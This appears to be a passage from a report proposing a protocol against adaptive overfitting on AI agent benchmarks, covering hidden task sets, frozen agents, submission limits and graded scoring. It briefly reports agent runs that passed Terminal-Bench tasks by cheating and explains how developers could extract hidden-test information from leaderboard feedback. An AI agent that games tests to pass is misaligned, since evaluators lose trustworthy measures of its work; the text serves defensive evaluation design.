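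The evidence for adaptive overfitting is much weaker. Badertdinov and colleagues say that developers often built and tuned scaffolds on parts of SWE-bench, which creates an opportunity for overfitting. But none of these studies compared agents tuned on SWE-bench with similar untuned agents on matched hidden tasks. The 0.9-point inflation that Xu and colleagues estimated for Verified excludes any error from tuning. The 24-point gap between Verified and Live reflects harder tasks as well as unknown amounts of contamination and overfitting.

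Some successes can't be traced to a single cause from the score alone. In one Verified task, the faulty tests require a function called get_annotation, a name that appears nowhere in the description. An agent might pass because its model reproduces the original fix from its training data, which is contamination. It might also pass because a developer saw earlier versions fail and adjusted the prompt until one succeeded, which is adaptive overfitting. To tell these apart, an auditor would need the model's training data and a record of every change to the scaffold, and companies usually publish neither.

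## An evaluation protocol that limits adaptive overfitting

An organiser can't stop developers from tuning agents to tasks they can see, but can score the agents on other tasks and limit what developers learn from those scores. This protocol does both for a benchmark of 1,000 contributed tasks. Its exact numbers, such as four submissions a year, are reasonable rather than optimal.

### Three sets of tasks

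| Set | Tasks | Use | What developers see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 300 | Development | Tasks, graders, logs and all scores |
| Hidden | 500 | Leaderboard | A rounded score after a clear improvement |
| Reserve | 200 | Yearly check on the leaderboard | Averages over groups of agents |

Developers can tune to the public tasks as much as they like, because scores on those tasks never count towards the leaderboard. This removes the most direct way to overfit.

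The organiser should randomly assign contributors, rather than individual tasks, to the public or hidden set, so that each person's tasks stay together. Suppose 200 people wrote five tasks each. If the organiser split the tasks individually, 76% of the hidden tasks would have at least one public task by the same person. A developer who adapted an agent to that person's file formats would also raise its score on the hidden tasks. Contributors who drew on the same source, such as one code project, should also be in the same set.

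Keeping each contributor's tasks together makes the hidden score less precise, because its 500 tasks come from 100 people instead of nearly all 200. If results on tasks by the same person have a correlation of 0.3, the effective number of tasks falls from about 312 to 227. At a score of 50%, the standard error rises from 2.8 to 3.3 percentage points.

Errors are harder to find in hidden tasks, which is a common objection to hiding them. OpenAI found the broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro because it could read them. Random assignment partly answers this objection, because the public tasks are then a fair sample of the whole collection. If users find faults in 30 of the 300 public tasks, about a tenth of the hidden tasks probably have faults too, and the organiser knows what kinds to look for. Outside reviewers who don't submit agents can also inspect the hidden tasks in confidence.

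### Freezing the agent and running it

Before scoring starts, the submitter hands over the complete agent, including the model version, prompts, tools, retry rule and spending limit. No part of it may change after the first run on the hidden tasks. This prevents the submitter from trying several configurations on those tasks and entering only the best one.

The protocol has to freeze the scaffold along with the model. In the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, GPT models scored higher in Codex's command-line scaffold than in a basic one called Terminus-2. The gap ranged from 4% for GPT-5.4 to 25% for GPT-5.

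Freezing works less well for models that run on a company's servers. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace a model's weights without notice, and that resellers can serve differently compressed versions under one name. The organiser should therefore record the date of every run.

The organiser then runs the agent, so the submitter can't report only the luckiest of several runs. SWE-bench's organisers did this in February 2026, when they tested current models in their own simple scaffold. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, welcomed the results because they weren't reported by the companies that made the models. Epoch AI also cuts off network access during its SWE-bench runs and deletes the part of each project's history that contains the fix.

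A leaderboard can still list results that submitters produced, as long as it labels them. Princeton University's *SWE-bench Verified Mini* page marks results that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard team has reproduced. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of whether agents discriminate, distinguishes between scores recalculated from saved logs and scores from new runs on its private tasks.

Running every agent is expensive. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs, or $1.84 each. On Terminal-Bench-Science, agents' average costs ranged from $1.81 to $68 per run. At those prices, three runs on each of 500 hidden tasks would cost between about $2,700 and $102,000 per submission. Wohnig and colleagues suggest that submitters pay for the computing. Small teams may then need help, which can create a conflict of interest. For example, Kapoor and colleagues received free model access from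 OpenAI and Google, whose models they rank.

Unless the organiser can run the model on its own computers, the provider also receives the text of every hidden task. A contract can forbid the provider from storing that text or training on it, but the organiser can't easily check whether the provider complies. AgentFairBench puts a rare marker on each private item. A model that reproduces the marker may have been trained on leaked items, but it could also have learned the marker from the project's public files, which contain it too. A marker found only in the hidden tasks would be better evidence of a leak. The organiser can also check whether a provider's later models improve more on tasks already sent to that provider than on new ones.

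### Submission limits and repeated runs

Each organisation may submit four agents a year, and its subsidiaries and partners share that limit. The limit has to apply to organisations because Zheng showed that the Ladder's error grows much faster with the number of accounts than with the number of submissions.

Zheng also describes an attack that needs only exact ranks. A participant submits answers from two accounts, with only one answer differing between them. Whichever account ranks higher has the better answer. The participant then uses the lower-ranked account to test a change to another answer, and repeats this until every answer is correct. Hiding the scores doesn't prevent this, so the leaderboard should show agents with similar scores as tied.

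The organiser runs each agent three times on every task and averages the scores from all the runs. It fixes the number of runs in advance and repeats a run only if the organiser's own equipment caused it to fail. These rules prevent a submitter from getting another try after an unlucky run.

Running an agent more times on the same task can't replace testing it on more tasks. *Beyond Gain* (2026) examined when agents no longer need added instructions, called skills. Average scores over three runs of one task had a reliability of 0.90, but the reliability across two different tasks for the same skill was only 0.41.

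Repeated runs also show how consistent an agent is. Suppose one agent has a 50% chance of solving each task, while another always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest. Both average 50%. In three attempts, the first solves 87.5% of tasks at least once but only 12.5% every time. The second scores 50% on both measures. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) recommends reporting all three numbers with their uncertainties.

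### Releasing a score only after a clear improvement

An organisation's first submission receives a score, rounded to the nearest 2 points. After that, the organiser compares each new agent with the organisation's previous best, task by task. If the improvement isn't clear, the organiser tells the organisation only that. The organiser compares the new agent with the leader in the same way to decide whether it takes first place or shares it.

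If the new agent and the leader get different results on 20% of the 500 tasks, the *paired standard error*, which is the standard error of the difference between their scores, is

√( 0.20 / 500 ) = 2 points.

The protocol requires a lead of two standard errors, or 4 points, so the new agent would need to win at least 60 of the 100 disputed tasks.

Repeated runs lower the required lead. If half the disagreement came from run-to-run chance, three runs would reduce the standard error to 1.6 points and the required lead to 3.3. But if the differences between agents have a correlation of 0.3 within each contributor's five tasks, the single-run standard error rises to 3.0 points and the required lead to 5.9. The organiser should therefore group tasks by contributor when calculating the standard error.

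The lead must also be at least 2 points. Without this minimum, a developer could accumulate small false gains by submitting nearly identical agents, for which the standard error is tiny. In the earlier example of ordinary tuning, each new prompt changed the result on ten random tasks. A prompt would now pass only if all ten changes were improvements, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance.

Some false improvements will still pass. If ten organisations submitted 40 agents a year in total and none was better, about one would still exceed two standard errors by chance. The organiser therefore runs the leading agents on the reserve once a year. If two agents' results differ on 20% of the reserve tasks, the standard error of the difference between their scores is 3.2 points, which is too large to confirm a 4-point lead. But the reserve can show whether frequently submitted agents lose more points than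 others on average.

The worst-case guarantee remains weak. Suppose an organisation submits 12 agents over three years and the organiser publishes at most three of their scores. If the organisation learns only from its own results, the earlier formula for short answers gives a guaranteed margin of 14.7 points. If it received 12 plain scores instead, the margin would be 28.0 points.

Developers may also object that the rule hides real progress. An agent that is really 4 points better would pass only about half the time. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) found that current leaderboards can't reliably show such small differences either. In September 2026, the top ten agents on SWE-bench Verified were within 3.6 points of each other, and no pair differed significantly.

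Faulty tests make those small differences even less meaningful. With stricter tests, 10.8% to 23.2% of each agent's passing patches failed. This rate varied between agents by about 2 points, while neighbours on the leaderboard were typically 0.2 to 0.4 points apart. Dong and colleagues therefore recommend showing groups of agents that the benchmark can't distinguish.

### What to publish, and when

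The organiser can publish everything about the public tasks immediately, so developers still have full logs for finding faults. With each hidden score, the organiser also publishes the cost, the grader version and the share of runs that the grader scored. Liu recommends publishing this share because it would have exposed the ungraded runs on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. Only the overall score should trigger a release, since Allouah and Duchi showed that keeping separate records on many measures weakens the protection.

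The organiser keeps the logs and the results on individual hidden tasks private until those tasks retire, which delays useful research. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, asks organisers to publish a simple file with one row for each pair of agent and task, so that anyone can look for redundant tasks or signs that a benchmark has become too easy. The organiser can publish this file when the tasks retire and give independent auditors earlier access.

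Users also have to trust that the organiser doesn't change tasks to favour someone. Wohnig and colleagues propose publishing a *hash* of each test and its answers before use. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and almost any change to the file produces a different code. When a task becomes public, anyone can check it against its hash. However, a hash can't show whether the organiser secretly gave the task to a developer.

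### Replacing and retiring tasks

Each year the organiser selects contributors at random and retires all of their tasks, replacing 100 of the 500 hidden tasks with new ones. The organiser then adds the retired tasks and their logs to the public set. Replacing tasks limits how long developers can adapt to any one of them, and publishing the retired ones lets outsiders find faults that reviewers missed.

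Wohnig and colleagues also propose replacing a fixed share of questions in every round. *ClawProBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on workplace-style tasks, advises organisers to rotate tasks or delay their release, and to keep a public record of repairs and retired tasks. Before each replacement, the organiser can run the leading agents on the outgoing and incoming tasks. If both sets went through the same selection process, the difference in scores estimates the fresh-sample gap.

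Tasks that nearly every agent passes can still be worth keeping. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) lists 28 such tasks as candidates for replacement because they do little to help rank agents, but 26 of them test whether an agent resists unsafe pressure or reports misconduct. Keeping those 26 would help catch a future agent that fails them. Removing them would also lower the average safety score even though no agent had changed.

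When a benchmark gets new tasks, its old scores are hard to compare with new ones. One solution is to run a few reference agents on both versions of the benchmark. Dong and colleagues tried this with two halves of ALE-Bench, a set of programming contests, and made the new half harder. Linking the halves by re-running three reference agents came within 1 to 3 points of the accuracy of re-running every old model.

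Finding enough new tasks may be harder than running them. At Terminal-Bench-Science's ratio of pull requests to finished tasks, 100 new tasks would take about 550 pull requests.

### Contributors who also submit agents

Suppose a company wrote 50 of the 500 hidden tasks, and its agent solves 90% of those but only 60% of the others. The agent's overall score is 3 points higher than it would be without those 50 tasks. The organiser can remove this advantage by leaving them out whenever it compares the company's agent with another. If one agent succeeds where the other fails on 20% of tasks, leaving out the 50 raises the paired standard error only from 2.0 to 2.1 points.

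The same rule should apply to tasks written by a company's employees and paid suppliers. If a data supplier does not want to name its customers, its tasks can go into the public set. Nobody who can read the hidden tasks should submit an agent or advise someone who does. Developers should also state what benchmark material they had seen before each entry. ClawProBench, for example, recommends separate labels for agents tuned on development tasks and agents exposed to the benchmark itself.

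### Re-scoring after a repair

When the organiser repairs a task, every agent needs a new score on it. If only the grader changed, the organiser can re-grade saved runs. If the instruction, environment or time limit changed, the organiser has to rerun the frozen agents. Some of their models will no longer be available, so the organiser should leave the task out of any comparison that involves those agents.

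The Holistic Agent Leaderboard shows the risk of correcting one agent's score at a time. On CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce scientific results, Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code scored 77.8%. Manual grading raised this to 95.5%, and Kapoor and colleagues declared the benchmark solved. The front page shows no manual score for the second-place agent, which scored 62.2%, so readers can't tell how much of the gap would remain if both agents had been graded manually.

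Liu recommends publishing a task-by-task list of changes after every re-grade, and stopping the re-grade if too many replayed actions produce different results from the originals. The organiser of a hidden benchmark should withhold that list until the tasks are retired. Even a change in the total score can reveal something about a hidden task, so the organiser should collect repairs and release them together once a year.

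### Existing leaderboards and proposals

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard comes closest to the protocol's running conditions. Its *harness*, the software that runs the evaluations, can test any agent that has a simple standard interface, using hundreds of virtual machines. Earlier studies had tested four or more of the leaderboard's nine models in the same scaffold on only two of its nine benchmarks.

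This common harness reduces differences in set-up and makes it harder for submitters to report only selected runs. The logs also helped Kapoor and colleagues discover that one scaffold's examples included real test tasks, but only after paying for the runs. The leaderboard uses existing benchmarks and adds no hidden set, so developers can still tune to its tasks. According to Ndzomga, it also ran each combination of model and scaffold only once. Nobody has measured the leaderboard's effect on adaptive overfitting. Its organisers have paused adding new models while they study reliability.

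ARC Prize already hides most of its tasks and replaces them regularly. The scaffold that nearly solved one environment failed completely on another, so scores on familiar tasks aren't enough. But the gap between ARC Prize's public and semi-private scores doesn't show whether the private sets are still free of overfitting, because leaks could also shrink it.

Wohnig and colleagues want AI evaluation to resemble a supervised exam. Their proposed platform, PeerBench, would run every model on secret tasks in the same sealed environment. Outside *validators* would write and review the tests, and would lose standing for bad conduct. This addresses the concern that the owner of a private benchmark controls access, tasks and scoring. But more people could leak tasks, and the proposed scores for separate subjects would give developers more feedback to adapt to. Wohnig and colleagues offer their PeerBench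 prototype as an addition to open benchmarks, but they report no measured effect on overfitting.

Other researchers focus on disclosure. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) begins with two reports that gave the same model SWE-bench Verified scores about ten points apart. The reports used different scaffolds and omitted too much detail for readers to tell whether the scores were comparable. The paper then scores 12 benchmark papers from 0 to 1 on how fully they describe the benchmark, the scaffold and its environment, the model settings, the cost and the types of failure.

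The eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, compared with 0.66 for four papers on ordinary question sets. None of the eight reported the cost of its runs or gave an exact fingerprint of its software environment. One person scored all the papers in a single pass. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) proposes a more detailed form that also covers time limits, memory, retries and how the agent checks its own output.

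Disclosure helps others check that an agent was frozen, but it doesn't prevent overfitting. The form used by Moghadasi and Ghaderi has no field for how many versions a developer tried. An organiser should add one, because outsiders need that number to judge how much selection took place.

Audits can also look for leaks. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) describes two web searches for each of 20 SWE-bench tasks. The auditors treated search results and suspicious logs only as leads until a person had checked them. Web searches are risky for hidden tasks because they reveal the task's wording to the search company.

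### Scoring only tasks of middling difficulty

Ndzomga proposes ranking agents more cheaply by testing new ones only on tasks that 30% to 70% of past attempts solved. If an agent solves a task with probability *p*, the information its result gives about the agent's ability is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest at 50%. Tasks that all agents pass or all agents fail don't help rank them.

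The method needed 44% to 70% fewer tasks on seven agent benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, it kept 39 of 89 tasks. Across different tests of the method, the average rank correlation with the full benchmark was 0.94 and the lowest was 0.87. For random selections of the same size, the correlation fell as low as 0.54. The method didn't suit SciCode, where only four of 65 tasks were in the required range.

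The shorter tests were less reliable for predicting full scores, especially with unfamiliar scaffolds. Ndzomga therefore recommends using them only for rankings and running the full benchmark after large jumps in ability. At least five to ten agents have to complete the full benchmark first, and stable results require about 15.

Selecting tasks from past results can bias comparisons between old and new agents. As an extreme case, suppose ten agents each had a 20% chance of solving every task, and each attempted every task once. By luck, about a third of the tasks would be solved by three to seven agents, and the organiser would keep those. On the selected tasks, the old agents' recorded scores would average 35%, while an equally good new agent would score only 20%. Rerunning the old agents on the selected tasks would remove this bias.

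A test of only the middling tasks can miss progress on the hardest ones, and running the old agents again can't fix that. If a new agent solves 40 of the 100 hidden tasks that no past agent solved, its score rises by 8 points on the full set of 500 but not at all on the middling tasks. A smaller test also weakens the guarantee. If it keeps 210 of the 500 tasks, the worst-case margin for the same feedback is 1.5 times as wide.

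The organiser could first test each agent on the tasks of medium difficulty and run the full hidden set only for agents that aren't clearly behind. The list of selected tasks must stay secret, because it shows where small changes are most likely to affect the ranking. Agents that do well only on very hard tasks could fail the first check, so the organiser should sometimes run the full set on agents that fail it.

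### Graded credit

On some tasks, pass-or-fail scoring loses information about how well an agent did. ALE-Bench's ordinary scores separate its top ten models into three groups. When Dong and colleagues counted only whether each model matched the median human, all ten fell into one group, even though nearly half of all runs in the data beat that human.

They propose a score based on a measured quantity *J*, such as running time. A valid solution scores

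log( J / J_base ) / log( J_ref / J_base ),

where J_base is a basic solution's result and J_ref is an expert's. The score can't fall below 0 or rise above 3, and an invalid solution scores 0. If the basic solution takes 100 seconds and the expert's takes 25, an agent's 12.5-second solution scores log 8 / log 4 = 1.5. The upper limit keeps one unusual task from dominating the average.

Dong and colleagues also re-ran 13 Terminal-Bench tasks with four models. Three models tied on passes, but on one task a typical solution from Claude Opus 5 was 10.9 times as fast as the starting version, compared with 1.3 times for the other two. Two runs that had passed by cheating also stood out in the measurements. But only 18 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 measure a quantity like speed, and none of the 30 SWE-bench Verified tasks in their sample did.

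Other benchmarks give partial credit for meeting some of a task's requirements. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, four models fully solved the task in 1.0% to 3.8% of their runs, but their partial scores ranged from 32.2% to 40.0%, with one model clearly ahead. A solution that lacks an essential property can't score above a limit such as 60%.

Partial credit can also depend on the judge. In *Bank-World* (2026), a test of banking work, Claude Opus had the highest full-pass rate on multi-turn conversations under both AI judges, but Gemini led on average partial score under one judge, 0.571 to 0.566. Neither difference was conclusive.

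Graded credit can reveal more about a hidden test than pass-or-fail credit. A total score on 500 pass-or-fail tasks has 501 possible values, while an unrounded graded score can have far more. A submitter could slow an agent's solutions by a different amount on each task, then use the exact average to work out which tasks the agent had passed. Rounding prevents most of this. On Dong and colleagues' scale, rounding to the nearest 2% of the expert's score leaves 151 possible values.

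Even a rounded graded score is more sensitive to single tasks than a pass-or-fail score. One task can change the average by 0.6% of the expert's score, compared with 0.2 points for pass-or-fail, so the worst-case margin for one fixed agent on 500 tasks triples from 6.1 to 18.2 points. Under the protocol, developers could receive full graded results on the public tasks. The hidden leaderboard would use one main score, chosen in advance, and show the others only alongside it.

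### A minimum version for volunteers

A volunteer project that cannot maintain 500 hidden tasks can instead collect 100 new ones for a yearly round, from contributors who have no tasks in the public set. Each organisation submits one frozen agent, and the project runs every agent once before it publishes any results. It then releases all the tasks, logs and scores.

Since nobody sees a result before submitting, the guarantee for agents fixed in advance applies. The project doesn't need the Ladder and only has to keep the tasks secret for one round. Outsiders can look for faults soon after it ends. Text that providers receive during the round can't help the agents being tested, as long as the models stay frozen.

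The 1,000 runs for ten agents would cost between $1,800 and $68,000 at Terminal-Bench-Science's prices, so the project may have to limit spending or ask submitters to pay. The results would also be imprecise, because if two agents get different results on 20% of the same tasks, the standard error of the difference between their scores is 4.5 points. A lead would have to be about 9 points to be clear.

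A project that can't pay for evaluation runs can still require a disclosure form that includes the number of versions tried. It can also label scores that nobody has reproduced and list agents as tied when their scores differ by less than two standard errors.
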